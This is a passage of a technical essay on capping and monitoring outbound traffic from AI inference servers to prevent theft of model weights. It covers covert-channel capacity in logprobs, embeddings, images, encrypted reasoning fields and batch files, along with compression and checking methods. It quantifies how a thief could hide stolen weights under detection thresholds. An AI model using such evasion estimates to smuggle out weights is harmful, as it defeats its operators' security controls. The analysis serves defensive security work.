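The 0.001 is an assumption, and a noisier service would leave more room to hide data. An operator would need to measure how much its own machines disagree. The closest published methods compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. An embedding is usually a version of the final activations. *DiFR* (2025), on which Rinberg and several of his co-authors also worked, has the server and a trusted verifier compress the activations at each token in the same random way and compare the results. The paper reports that this method can detect a server running a cheaper, 4-bit version of the model from as few as two tokens. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) compares recorded activations with recomputed ones and finds that the error grows with the length of the computation the checker repeats in one go. A checker can therefore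 keep its tolerance small by recording intermediate results more often.

These methods check whether the server ran the right model, which is easier than bounding how much it could hide. An alteration small enough to stay within the tolerance would pass. Rinberg and colleagues point out that matching activations show only that a text is consistent with the model, because a server could have written the text some other way and computed the activations afterwards. Embeddings don't have this weakness, because the numbers being compared are themselves the output.

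The cleanest solution would be to eliminate the noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that common inference software is already deterministic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same bits. The paper reports reproducing results exactly without the slower settings that normally guarantee determinism, as long as the operator has recorded the right information about the run and the software avoids a class of operations whose order varies. It also reports reproducing results across different NVIDIA chips by emulating them in software. If this works at the scale of a commercial service, each logprob and embedding would have one acceptable value, and its covert capacity would be zero. This holds only if the thief can't control the record of the run, because any condition he could choose would let him vary the output again.

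### Images, speech and video

The noise that changes the last digits of a logprob can change a whole picture. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave six image models the same prompt and seed, and compared the picture each made alone with the one it made in a batch. Repeated runs under identical conditions matched bit for bit, but most models produced a different picture when the batch or the type of GPU changed. The size of the difference varied widely. HiDream-O1 made identical pictures alone and in a batch in two of the three number formats tested. Pictures from Stable Diffusion XL changed by an average of about two levels on the 0–255 scale for each colour value. Emu3.5 never produced an exact match in a test with 100 prompts, and the average change was about 35 levels. Most of the altered pictures were as good as the originals, although some that contained digits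 or counters were visibly worse.

A checker that reproduces the batch and the hardware can therefore demand an exact match, which leaves no room for hidden data in the pixels. A checker that knows only the prompt and the seed has to tolerate differences. If it accepted any image whose colour values were all within two levels of its own, each value would have five acceptable settings and could encode 2.3 bits. A 1024×1024 image could then hide about 0.9 MB of data in its 3.1 MB. Genuine rounding differences form patterns across an image and do not affect each value independently, so a better checker would leave less room for hidden data.

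The large changes in Emu3.5 may exaggerate the difficulty. Emu3.5 is autoregressive, so it builds a picture from tokens one after another. When Conde and colleagues regenerated a picture from scratch, one early difference could alter everything after it. The method of Rinberg and colleagues avoids that problem by checking each token given the ones before it. Emu3.5 makes a 512×512 picture from 1,024 tokens. If the 0.08 bits per token measured for text also held for image tokens, which nobody has shown, the picture could hide only about ten bytes. The inference server would have to send the tokens to a trusted machine, which would turn them into pixels. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine the whole picture in steps, have no such tokens to check.

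Outside AI, researchers who study data hidden in ordinary photographs commonly test detectors on payloads of 0.1 to 0.5 bits per pixel, or 13 KB to 66 KB for a 1024×1024 image. Larger payloads are easier to detect. Under the square root law, if a hiding method leaves some statistical trace, the amount of data someone can safely hide grows only with the square root of the volume of cover material. Four times as many pictures would therefore safely hide only twice as much data, if the checker examines them together.

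An operator can also reduce the capacity without recomputing anything, by having a trusted machine decode each file and write a new one. This removes data that isn't part of the picture, such as descriptive fields and spare bytes. It also removes any data the server hid in its choice of encoding, since many different PNG files decode to the same pixels. If the new file is in a lossy format such as JPEG, the machine also discards much of the fine variation in the pixels, and the size of the new file limits how much hidden data can get through. A new PNG would preserve every pixel, along with anything hidden in them.

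Re-encoding does not remove hidden data that can survive compression. Image watermarks, which must survive both compression and editing, typically carry 30 to 100 bits. At 100 bits per picture, hiding a terabyte would take 80 billion pictures. A thief might fit in more than a watermark does, because his data only has to survive one known conversion. He could also encode data in the choice of what the picture shows, which re-encoding preserves, but choosing one of a million equally good pictures conveys only 20 bits.

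There is much less evidence for speech and video. For speech at 24,000 samples a second, each bit per sample that a checker could not predict would leave room for 3 KB of stolen data a second, or 180 KB a minute. If a trusted machine compressed the recording to 64 kilobits a second, the entire file, including the speech itself, would be 8 KB a second. The ten-second video clips described earlier are at most about 400 KB a second. If a checker could not account for 1 per cent of that, a thief could hide 4 KB in each second of video, as much data as the text one accelerator produces in a second of work at the speed assumed earlier.

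### Fields that the company encrypts

Some APIs return data that the customer is not supposed to read. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often withhold it, partly because it would be useful for distillation. In a long conversation, though, the model may need its earlier reasoning. A company that does not want to store this reasoning can encrypt it and give it to the customer, whose software sends it back with the next request.

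The three largest American providers have all offered fields of this kind. OpenAI's Responses API can return encrypted reasoning, which is useful to customers who do not let the company store their data. Anthropic's API attaches a "signature" to a model's thinking. For models that show customers only a summary of that thinking, the signature contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Google's Gemini API returns "thought signatures", encrypted representations of the model's reasoning.

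The size of such a field depends on how much the model reasoned. If it contains the full reasoning text, 10,000 tokens take 40 KB, or 53 KB in base64, which is at least 20 times the size of a 500-token answer. Like streaming padding, encrypted data does not compress.

Without the key, nobody can distinguish well-encrypted data from random data. A gateway without the key therefore cannot distinguish a legitimate string from any other string of the right length, so the entire encrypted field could hide stolen data. A 10,000-token field could carry 40 KB of stolen weights, 8,000 times as much as the checked text of the answer. About 25 million such replies could carry a terabyte.

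Only a trusted machine that holds the key can check the field. It has to decrypt the reasoning and compare it with the model's own output, using the same check as for visible text. Successful decryption alone shows only that whoever encrypted the data had the key, and a compromised inference server might well have it. With this check, at the estimated 0.08 bits per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning could hide about 100 bytes.

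A simpler approach is to keep the key off the inference server. The server would pass its reasoning as ordinary text to a trusted gateway, which would log it for checking, encrypt it and send it on. The gateway should also generate the random number that encryption normally adds to each message. That number is usually 12 bytes long, so it could hide more than twice as much data as the checked 500-token answer. The gateway should also generate other random-looking parts of a reply, such as request identifiers and the padding that OpenAI adds to streamed events.

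## What happens to an output budget when these features are switched on?

An operator sets an output budget by estimating how many bytes customers will need and adding room for error. The estimate starts from the size of the average reply:

mean reply = Σ (share of requests that use a feature × size of the reply)

Multiplying this by the number of requests a day gives the expected traffic. A feature that few customers use can make up most of the total if its replies are large enough. If the operator raises the output allowance to fit this traffic, a thief inside the server can fill all of it with stolen weights, including the part added for pictures.

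### Peaks and spare room

A cap equal to average traffic would cut customers off whenever demand rose above average, so the operator has to allow for busy periods. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post by Rinberg, suggests a standard networking method called a token bucket (unrelated to text tokens). The sender has an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a fixed maximum, and every outgoing byte uses some of it. Traffic can exceed the refill rate for a few minutes but not for a whole day.

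In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested whether a limit on the links between machines could show outsiders that a company was serving customers and not training a new model. They built a simple version with two alarms, one for traffic above 1 MB a second and one for more than 2 GB in an hour. The hourly limit averages about 0.56 MB a second, so traffic can approach the first limit only in bursts. At one request every two seconds, text traffic stayed far below 1 MB a second, while 1024×1024 images caused peaks of about 700 KB a second. Short videos caused less traffic than images because they took longer to compute. They conclude that a limit should fit the request rate and the size of the output. Their cluster had only four GPUs, and they recommend repeating the tests on realistic hardware.

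Large files also need more spare capacity than text. Suppose a site answers 100 requests a second with 2 KB of text each. It sends about 200 KB a second, give or take roughly 10 per cent from chance variation in arrivals. If one request a second, on average, returns a 1.5 MB image instead, then in about one second in 50 the site will return four or more images and send at least 6 MB, against an average of 1.7 MB. A token bucket can absorb such bursts, but not a week in which customers request twice as many images as the operator predicted.

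Spare room under the cap also helps an attacker. If a service averages 1 TB a day under a 2 TB cap, an attacker can send out 1 TB in a day while every customer still gets an answer. One reader of Rinberg's post argued that how much an attacker can take unnoticed depends on this margin and on how long an obvious attack can continue. Rinberg agreed that the margin matters but guessed that it would not change the order of magnitude.

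An operator can lower the starting figure by keeping some traffic inside. Greenblatt points out in a post for Redwood Research that the prompt never has to come back out. If the model writes several drafts, only the best one needs to leave. Greenblatt also suggests giving the company's own researchers a separate zone next to the servers, so that their heavy use of the model doesn't count against the outer limit.

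### One image in a hundred replies

Take a service that sends 500 million text replies a day, averaging 2 KB each, or 1 TB in total. Its model also takes up 1 TB, so a thief who controls every outgoing byte needs one day to copy it. Now suppose that 1 per cent of requests return a 1.5 MB image instead of text. That is the size that Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume for a compressed 1024×1024 picture. The mean reply becomes

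0.99 × 2 KB + 0.01 × 1,500 KB ≈ 17 KB

which is 8.5 times as much. The operator has to raise the cap from 1 TB a day to 8.5 TB, and the theft now takes 2.8 hours. Images are 1 per cent of the replies and 88 per cent of the bytes.

The budget is very sensitive to the share of requests that produce images. One image in every 750 requests doubles it. If the share rises to 2 per cent for a day, the service needs 16 TB, so an operator who wants to avoid refusing customers has to plan for the busiest day of the feature with the largest output. By comparison, a 10 per cent error in forecasting the number of text replies would hardly matter.

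### Compressing the text with a model on both sides

Text can be compressed much more than model weights can. A weight is typically a 16-bit number, and Cloudflare's *Unweight* explains that half of those bits look random and can't be usefully compressed. Its method shrinks the weights by only about 22 per cent. A language model can often predict the next word of a text, so a compressor that uses one only has to send what the model could not predict.

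Greenblatt's design uses two data centres. The inner one holds the valuable model and a copy of a weaker model that the company could tolerate losing. The outer one deals with customers and holds only the weaker model. The outer centre passes in the prompt with an identifying number. The inner centre writes the answer, compresses it with the weaker model and sends back the result with the same number. The outer centre then uses its own copy of the weaker model to recover the full text.

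The compression method is arithmetic coding. The coder takes the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible next tokens in proportion to the probabilities that the weaker model gives them. It keeps the slice for the actual token, divides that slice in the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the answer. It then sends a binary number that lies inside the final slice. The receiver makes the same divisions with the same model and reads the tokens back. A token with probability p costs

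−log₂ p bits

or one bit for a token the model gave an even chance, 0.01 bits for one it thought 99 per cent likely, and ten bits for a one-in-a-thousand surprise.

Greenblatt's post includes an early experiment by Fabien Roger, who trained a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. The answers compressed to less than one bit per token. Reaching a tenth of a bit per token seemed unlikely without further measures, such as training the larger model to write text that the smaller one can predict easily.

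In their 2026 paper, Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger, Carlini and Warr tested the idea on text from LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, two large collections of real chatbot conversations. They compressed the text with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They sorted the LMSYS conversations by topic and trained small add-ons to the model, called LoRA adapters, for ten topics including code, role-play and translation. They also tried lossy compression, which changes the wording, on solutions to 90 AIME competition mathematics problems, asking Claude Opus to rewrite its own solution to each as briefly as possible while leaving enough to infer the answer.

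| Text | Method | Compressed size as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | gzip, a common general-purpose compressor | 0.77 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Mistral alone | 0.18 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Mistral with the adapter for the topic | 0.09 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Mistral with an adapter chosen from the prompt | 0.10 |
| WildChat | Mistral alone | 0.17 |
| WildChat | Mistral with the adapter for the topic | 0.10 |
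| AIME solutions | Mistral, original wording | 0.073 |
| AIME solutions | Mistral, brief rewrite | 0.039 |
| AIME solutions | Mistral, shortest of ten brief rewrites | 0.034 |

The prompt-only figure is the most relevant to a real service, because the outer data centre already has the prompt and can choose the same adapter without extra data. The program choosing the adapter picked the right topic only 55 per cent of the time, but a wrong adapter still gave 0.13 on average.

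The "original" in the last column is the text as a list of token numbers, which take about 15 bits each in Mistral's vocabulary, compared with about 32 bits per token for plain text. A ratio of 0.10 therefore means about 1.5 bits per token, roughly a twentyfold reduction from the 2 KB reply. The smaller baseline explains why gzip, which usually shrinks plain text to about a third, does so badly in the table.

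The paper's most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model inside runs an identical copy of the small one, which produces the same questions, so it sends only the ten answers. The small model then revises its draft. With this method Claude Haiku corrected 23 to 72 per cent of the mistakes that Opus would have avoided on the easier benchmarks, and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. These results overstate how well the method works, because Opus was given the correct solution before it answered. On the easier benchmarks Haiku did about as well when it answered its own questions. Rinberg says in the post that the scheme is not ready for production.

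Lossless compression also has practical problems. Both copies of the model must compute exactly the same probabilities, but the rounding differences described in the previous section can make them disagree, and one small mismatch can garble the rest of the answer. Rinberg and colleagues limit the damage by restarting the code at regular intervals, but they still call the problem open. UW SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025) also describes this nondeterminism as the main obstacle to building a compressor from a language model. *Waiting to Decompress*, by Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues, calls the inference speed of such methods "painfully low" and criticises recent papers for leaving out running time. A chat service can tolerate more delay than a database because it only has to decode as fast as the customer reads, but it would still have to run a second copy of the model for every answer.

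Packet headers can also cancel out the savings. At 1.5 bits a token, ten tokens of a streamed answer take about two bytes, while an ordinary internet packet header takes 40. Greenblatt suggests combining about 128 customers' answers in each message and perhaps writing a new network protocol.

Suppose that all this works and text shrinks tenfold, from 2 KB to 200 bytes a reply. The text-only service now sends 0.1 TB a day, and the theft takes ten days. If 1 per cent of requests return an image of the same size as before, the mean reply is

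0.99 × 0.2 KB + 0.01 × 1,500 KB ≈ 15.2 KB

or 76 times the text-only level, and the theft takes about three hours. Compression lengthened the theft by nine days when the service sent only text. With images it adds 20 minutes.

| Service | Mean reply | Traffic per day | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 KB | 1 TB | 1 day |
| Text and 1% images | 17 KB | 8.5 TB | 2.8 hours |
| Compressed text | 0.2 KB | 0.1 TB | 10 days |
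| Compressed text and 1% images | 15.2 KB | 7.6 TB | 3.2 hours |

A service that compresses its text has a much smaller output budget, so it takes fewer replies with these features to exceed it. The next table uses the payloads from earlier sections to show how common each feature has to be before it doubles the budget.

| Feature | Payload | Doubles a plain-text budget at | Doubles a compressed-text budget at |
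|---|---|---|---|
| Top-20 logprobs | 70 KB | 1 request in 35 | 1 in 350 |
| Image | 1.5 MB | 1 in 750 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Ten seconds of 720p video | 4 MB | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Full logits | 200 MB | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Logprobs increase output the least of the features in the table, but customers can request them with every reply. If every customer did, a budget sized for plain text would have to grow 36-fold.

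### How much depends on the assumptions

The multiples of 8.5 and 76 depend only on reply sizes and the share of images. The times also depend on traffic and model size, and public estimates of both are poor. Rinberg's estimate of 1 TB a day starts from OpenRouter's traffic of about a trillion tokens a day. At two bytes per token, that is 2 TB, but he gets 500 GB. He then halves the figure to count only output tokens and multiplies by four to scale from OpenRouter to OpenAI. Starting from the correct 2 TB, those steps give 4 TB. A reader suggested in a reply that only about a tenth of tokens are output, which would lower the answer to 0.8 TB. The two corrections nearly cancel, so 1 TB is still a reasonable order of magnitude.

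The same reader gave higher estimates for the largest companies. Google processed about a quadrillion tokens in July 2025. If a tenth of them were output, it sent about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB from each of ten data centres, and traffic has probably grown severalfold since then. For model size, the reader cited Elon Musk's statement that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.5 to 3 TB. The reader settled on 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB of weights, and Rinberg largely agreed. Within those ranges, copying the weights out of a text-only data centre would take between 2.4 hours and ten days, or between 17 minutes and 28 hours with 1 per cent images.

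A thief may also be able to shrink the weights. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired it by training it on a billion more tokens. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits, though it had only a twentieth as much repair training. Nobody has shown that this works on a frontier model, but if it did, the 2.8-hour theft would take about 12 minutes.

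The reader's figures are per data centre, so it matters where the cap applies. Suppose the example service has ten identical sites and gives each a tenth of the budget. A thief in one site then needs ten times as long, or 28 hours with images. A thief in all ten can copy a different part of the weights from each and still needs only 2.8 hours. Separate caps therefore help against a partial break-in, and an operator loses little by using them if it can predict each site's traffic. Sending all the image requests to one site doesn't solve the problem if that site also holds the main model, because the thief would target that site.

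The operator could also set a separate output limit for each request. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues recommend a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every message that leaves the inference server must answer a message that came in. A gateway could extend the rule to limit response sizes, allowing 1.5 MB only when a request asked for a picture. The thief's accomplices would then have to request many pictures, which the company might notice.

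The times so far assume that the thief uses the whole output budget. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only part of it, and images increase that part as well as the budget. At the 0.08 hidden bits per token estimated in the previous section, 1 TB of daily text (about 250 billion tokens) could hide 2.5 GB, so stealing a terabyte would take 400 days. Lossless compression does not change this, because it has to preserve the word choices that hide the data. It helps only against a thief who ignores customers' requests and fills the cable with stolen data. Better detection can still miss some theft. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* reports that some attacks hiding a few hundredths of a bit per token went unnoticed for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the terabyte would take about three years.

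Images could hide far more stolen data. If a tenth of each image file could carry it, the share Brown and colleagues assume for every kind of output, the 7.5 TB of daily images in the example could hide 750 GB. Sending out the terabyte would then take 1.3 days instead of 400. A checker that can reproduce images exactly would lower that share, but few services are likely to have one.

These figures still apply only if the thief can collect every customer's replies. Brown and colleagues limit him to the accounts he controls, at most 200,000 out of 100 million, and assume that the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching him each day. If the average user receives 30 KB of text a day, as in their model, copying an uncompressed 3.6 TB model would take about 6,000 days, and the thief would have a 0.2 per cent chance of finishing. If each user also receives one image a day, the copy takes 118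 days, and the chance rises to 89 per cent. Half an hour of speech a day cuts the time to six days, and half an hour of video, which they treat as a future possibility, cuts it to under four hours. The chance of detection is a guess, and they admit that it should rise as the thief becomes more active.

### Separate media models and single multimodal models

These calculations assume that the servers holding the main model also generate the images. If another model on other machines generates them, the main model only sends it a description. A 100-token description takes 400 bytes, so in the example the 5 million daily image requests would add 2 GB to the main servers' output instead of 7.5 TB. The main model's budget would fall slightly, because a description is shorter than an average reply.

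Brown and colleagues recommend this separation, with a limit on transfers between the internal systems. The limit is essential because without it, an attacker in the main servers could send the weights over a fast internal link to the image servers, which could then send them out with the pictures. The limit could be close to the 2 GB of descriptions sent each day. Pictures that customers upload, or that the image model returns for the main model to inspect, don't count as output because they travel into the main servers.

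A cap barely protects the image model itself. At 7.5 TB a day, an attacker could copy out a hypothetical 20 GB image model in about four minutes. A company may accept that risk if the image model is less dangerous or cheaper to replace than the main one. The same reasoning applies to separate speech and embedding models, which can have large output budgets as long as their servers don't hold the main model's weights. It doesn't apply to logprobs and logits, because the model that wrote the text has to produce them.

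This separation is not possible when a single model generates text as well as images or speech. The servers that hold the valuable weights must also send out the media, unless they send compact codes for another machine to turn into pixels or sound.

Public product information only partly shows which services run on their own servers. GPT Image, text-embedding-3-large and Gemini Omni Flash have separate names, so they could run on separate servers, but the names don't prove it. An image model could also be a modified copy of the flagship, in which case its servers would need the same protection, because a thief who copied it would get most of what he wanted. Speech is harder to classify. The recording and transcript that OpenAI's chat API returns together might come from one model that does both or from a text model connected to a speech model. Only the operator can tell which, and it needs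 to know before it sets a cap.

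## Do batch jobs make the problem worse or easier?

A single batch job can return a file far larger than anything a chat customer downloads, which makes it harder to cap server output. But the customer has agreed to wait up to a day for the file, so the operator has time to shrink and check it before sending it.

### From upload to download

To start a batch job, a customer uploads a file with one JSON request per line, each with its own identifier. The service processes the requests as capacity allows. The customer's software checks periodically whether the job has finished, then downloads the results. Answers may come back in a different order, so the software uses the identifiers to match each answer to its request.

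The three largest American providers offer similar terms. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Batch API*, Anthropic's *Batch processing* and Google's *Batch API*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per job | 50,000 | 100,000 | depends on file size |
| Largest input file | 200 MB | 256 MB | 2 GB |
| Time allowed | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24-hour target, 48-hour limit |
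| Discount | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Output besides text | embeddings, images, video | none | embeddings, images, speech |

Limits on batch size have grown quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing the Message Batches API* (2024) gives a limit of 10,000 queries per batch when the service launched in October 2024, a tenth of today's number. Google also sells its models through its cloud platform, and Google Cloud's *Batch inference* advertises hundreds of thousands of requests per batch.

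Batch answers can also be longer than ordinary ones. Anthropic normally stops a reply at 128,000 tokens, but a test feature raises the limit to 300,000 for batch requests to several models, including Claude Opus 5. One answer of that length can take more than an hour to generate and occupies 1.2 MB. A full job of such answers would total 120 GB, but it would cost $375,000 at Opus 5's batch price of $12.50 per million output tokens.

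### The size of a full job

The next table uses OpenAI's limit of 50,000 requests per batch and the reply sizes worked out earlier. OpenAI accepts the same settings in a batch as in an ordinary request, so customers can ask for logprobs wherever the model offers them. According to OpenAI's *Create batch*, an embeddings job can contain at most 50,000 texts in total, however the customer divides them among requests.

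| Full job of 50,000 | Payload | Result file | Files needed to reach 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers, 500 tokens each | 100 MB | about 125 MB | 8,000 |
| The same with top-20 logprobs | 3.6 GB | about 33 GB | 31 |
| Embeddings of 3,072 numbers | 610 MB | about 1.9 GB | 530 |
| Images of 1.5 MB each | 75 GB | about 100 GB | 10 |

The result file for text includes about 470 bytes of labels per answer, based on the length of OpenAI's sample line for the one-word answer "Hello." For video, the result file contains only an identifier for each clip, and the customer has 24 hours to download the clips separately. At 4 MB a clip, a full job would add 200 GB of downloads.

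Most real jobs are probably much smaller. OpenAI suggests using batches to run evaluations and classify large datasets, and Google's *Batch Mode in the Gemini API* describes a company, Reforged Labs, that uses them to label video advertisements. Such jobs have large inputs and small outputs. If 50,000 answers are one word each, the answers total about 200 KB and the metadata around them takes up 23 MB.

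Still, an operator cannot count on this, because the providers' limits apply mainly to what customers send. OpenAI does not limit output tokens in batches. A customer can create 2,000 batches an hour, which at 50,000 requests each would return 200 GB of text an hour. A separate limit on queued prompt tokens would stop most customers well short of that, but short prompts use little of it and can still produce long answers.

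Google's limits leave a similar gap. A one-line request like those in Google's examples takes about 120 bytes, so a 2 GB file could hold nearly 17 million of them. If each answer were 500 tokens, the output would take 33 GB. The prompts would total roughly 130 million tokens, and Google allows its highest-spending customers to queue a billion for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Google also limits file storage to 20 GB, which would prevent a job of this size if the limit covers result files.

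### What gets worse

Monitoring is less informative when customers routinely download huge files. At Security Level 3, RAND recommends alarms for sharp increases in throughput and for long connections, and a legitimate batch download can cause both. A terabyte of chat replies is 500 million messages, and a thief's accomplices would need a great many accounts to collect them. The same terabyte fits in 31 logprob files, and one account could request 31 jobs in an hour.

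Batch jobs also fill the hours when interactive traffic is low. In the earlier example, a service averages 1 TB a day of interactive text under a cap of 2 TB. Without batch jobs, traffic near the cap at three in the morning would stand out. If the operator sells the spare terabyte as batch text, traffic near the cap is normal all day. A thief who stays within the 0.08-bit limit could also hide twice as much data in checked text, 5 GB a day instead of 2.5 GB, and would need 200 days to copy a terabyte instead of 400.

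One advantage of filling the spare room with batch jobs is that every stolen byte then displaces a customer's byte. But the displaced customer is probably waiting for a batch, and a late batch is weak evidence of a break-in. Anthropic warns customers that it may slow processing when demand is high and that more requests may then expire. To distinguish theft from high demand, an operator would have to compare the backlog with the work its chips had actually done.

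The most serious change is that batch results can leave by another route. An ordinary reply passes back through the API server, where a gateway can measure it, but batch results go into storage first. OpenAI's customers download them through its Files API, which also receives their uploads. Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, can write them to a Cloud Storage location or a BigQuery table, according to *Gemini.APIs.Batches*, part of the documentation for the third-party client library gemini-ex. If the destination belongs to the customer, the data may never cross the connection on which the operator counts bytes.

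Batch output also accumulates in storage. Anthropic keeps results for 29 days and OpenAI for up to 30. A service that produced a terabyte of batch results a day could have 30 TB stored, and customers could download any of it more than once. A limit on downloads would have to allow for both the stored output and the repeat downloads. The operator should instead count bytes on the link from the inference servers to the storage, where each result passes once. Companies that sell their models through other firms' clouds need such a counter in each cloud. Anthropic, for example, also offers batches through Amazon Bedrock and Vertex AI.

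Stored files could help investigators find out what data left the server, but only if the operator keeps its own record, because customers can remove the files. Anthropic lets customers delete batch results at any time after processing, and OpenAI lets them set an expiry as short as one hour.

### What gets easier

Batch jobs allow enough time for strong compression. A full text job contains 25 million tokens, or about 100 MB. At the 1.5 bits per token that a language-model compressor achieved on chat text, it would shrink to about 4.7 MB. A machine outside the boundary could then restore the text and add the labels. At 1,000 tokens a second, one accelerator would restore it in about seven hours, within the 24-hour window. Packet headers cancel much of the saving in a streamed chat but are negligible for a single file. If rounding differences garble a passage, there is time for the outer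 machine to request it again. The extra time would save few bytes on embeddings and compressed images, which shrink much less.

The operator also chooses when to send each file. It can hold results until interactive traffic falls, or send them at a constant rate so that any excess is obvious. All three providers promise only a 24-hour turnaround, so such a schedule would not break any commitment. But Anthropic says most batches finish within an hour, and customers may have come to rely on that and might object to delays.

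Checking is more valuable for batch jobs because the operator can do it before release and block a suspicious file. In chat, the recomputation described earlier examines replies that the customer already has, so it can reveal a theft but cannot recover the data. For a first check of a batch, the operator could recompute a random 460 of the 50,000 answers, the sample size worked out earlier. At one false flag in 10,000 tokens, an honest sample would contain about 23 flagged tokens, so the operator would need to set its alarm above that number. If the sample looked suspicious, the operator could recompute the whole file. Recomputing every file in full would add between a fifth and a third to the computing needed to write the answers, on a service that already sells at half price.

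Batch jobs are also easier to reproduce exactly, because the operator can decide in advance which requests run together and on which chips, and record both. This matters most for generated images, which often change when the grouping or the hardware changes.

Finally, a person could review suspicious files before they leave. The nearest published measure based on a fixed delay is RAND's "time-buffered review", which RAND proposed for software. At Security Level 4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. This gives several people a chance to see the change and block it, so an attacker who has taken over a few employees' computers cannot push malicious code through overnight.

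At Security Level 5, RAND asks that several people review and approve any data leaving a completely isolated network, and that no more than 50 GB leave in a month. It describes such transfers as rare and intends the rule for training and research, but expects customer-facing models to run on specialised secure hardware that does not yet exist.

Neither rule would work for customers' jobs without changes. The 25 million tokens in a full text job are about 19 million words, which would take one person about 1,250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Many customers would also object to strangers reading their data. People could realistically review only the files that software had flagged, along with facts about the job such as its size, the account and the destination.

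A hold also does less than a cap if nobody detects the theft, because a 24-hour delay adds only one day however long the theft takes. The hold helps when someone does notice, since the operator can then destroy every file it is still holding. The held files must therefore be stored where a compromised inference server cannot release them.

### Shared cap or separate allowance

Under a shared cap, I would expect the harm to be larger, and the main reason is that

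 operators will want to raise the cap to fit the new traffic. In the example service, the cap of 2 TB a day lets a thief who controls every outgoing byte copy a 1 TB model in 12 hours. Selling only the spare room to batch customers leaves that figure unchanged, and the cost is weaker monitoring. Raising the cap by a terabyte to guarantee the batch traffic its own room cuts the time to eight hours.

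A separate allowance can be far smaller, because the operator can size it for compressed files. A terabyte of batch text compresses to about 50 GB.

| Arrangement | Cap per day | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive service only | 2 TB | 12 hours |
| Batch text fills the spare room | 2 TB | 12 hours |
| Shared cap raised to fit batch text | 3 TB | 8 hours |
| Separate allowance for compressed batch text | 2.05 TB | 11.7 hours |
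| Separate batch servers, thief in those only | 50 GB | 20 days |

The arrangement in the last row requires batch servers with their own copy of the weights and no access to the interactive route. It loses some of the savings from batch jobs, because the operator can no longer run them on the interactive chips during idle hours. It also doesn't protect the interactive servers, from which a thief could still copy the weights in 12 hours.

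Batches can lower a shared cap when customers move existing work into them. Suppose the example service needs its 2 TB cap because interactive traffic peaks at twice its average. If 30 per cent of that traffic moved to batches that ran only in quiet periods, the peak would fall to a rate of 1.4 TB a day. With the cap lowered to match, the theft would take 17 hours. But a half-price service also attracts new work, which does not reduce the peak.

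Batches have a much greater advantage under a very strict cap. For Security Level 4, RAND suggests limiting total output across all connections to something like 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, but says the threshold needs more research. For a 1 TB model, that is 137 MB a day, enough for one full job of uncompressed text or 29 full jobs of compressed text, which is about 1.4 million answers. One full job with top-20 logprobs would use 26 days' allowance, even in the compact format.

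## What can a customer learn about the model from richer outputs?

A customer who only sends queries can learn a great deal about a model from a few kilobytes of precise numbers, so a cap on bytes hardly constrains him.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied online services that trained small models for customers and charged for each prediction. Amazon, BigML, Google and Microsoft all returned a confidence value along with the predicted label. For logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, the confidence is

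p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where x is the input, a list of d numbers, and w and β are the model's d + 1 parameters. The logarithm of p / (1 − p) equals w·x + β, so every answer gives the customer one linear equation in the unknown parameters. Take a model with a single input number. If it returns 0.27 for x = 0 and 0.88 for x = 1, the logarithms are about −1 and 2. So β = −1 and w = 3, and the customer has the whole model after two queries.

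The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon, they used 650 queries to copy a model that recognises handwritten digits, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The 650 answers they received, with ten probabilities each, would fit in about 52 KB.

They also tried the obvious defence of returning only the label, which increased the number of queries needed but did not prevent copying. For models with several classes, they needed 26,000 queries on average to reach more than 99.9 per cent agreement, up to 100 times as many as with confidence values. For small neural networks with one hidden layer, about 108,000 queries per model gave 99 per cent agreement on test data.

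Language models are far too big to copy at this rate. The neural networks had only about 1,100 parameters on average, so the researchers used 100 queries per parameter. At the same ratio, a model with 500 billion parameters, which take up a terabyte at 16 bits each, would need 50 trillion queries. The example service, at 500 million replies a day, would take 274 years to answer them. A customer can therefore only copy a small part of the model or imitate its behaviour, and richer outputs help with both.

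### Why logits reveal the last layer

A language model computes a hidden vector at each position in a text, a list of h numbers that it uses to predict the next token. In the last step it multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has a row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and h columns:

logits = W × hidden vector

The hidden size h is much smaller than the vocabulary size V. Meta's early LLaMA models have hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192, while GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000. Each reply contains V logits, but only h of them can vary independently, so a collection of replies is low-rank.

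A toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of two shows the consequence.

| Token | Row of W | Logits in reply A, hidden vector (3, 1) | Logits in reply B, hidden vector (1, 2) | Logits in reply C, hidden vector (2, −1) |
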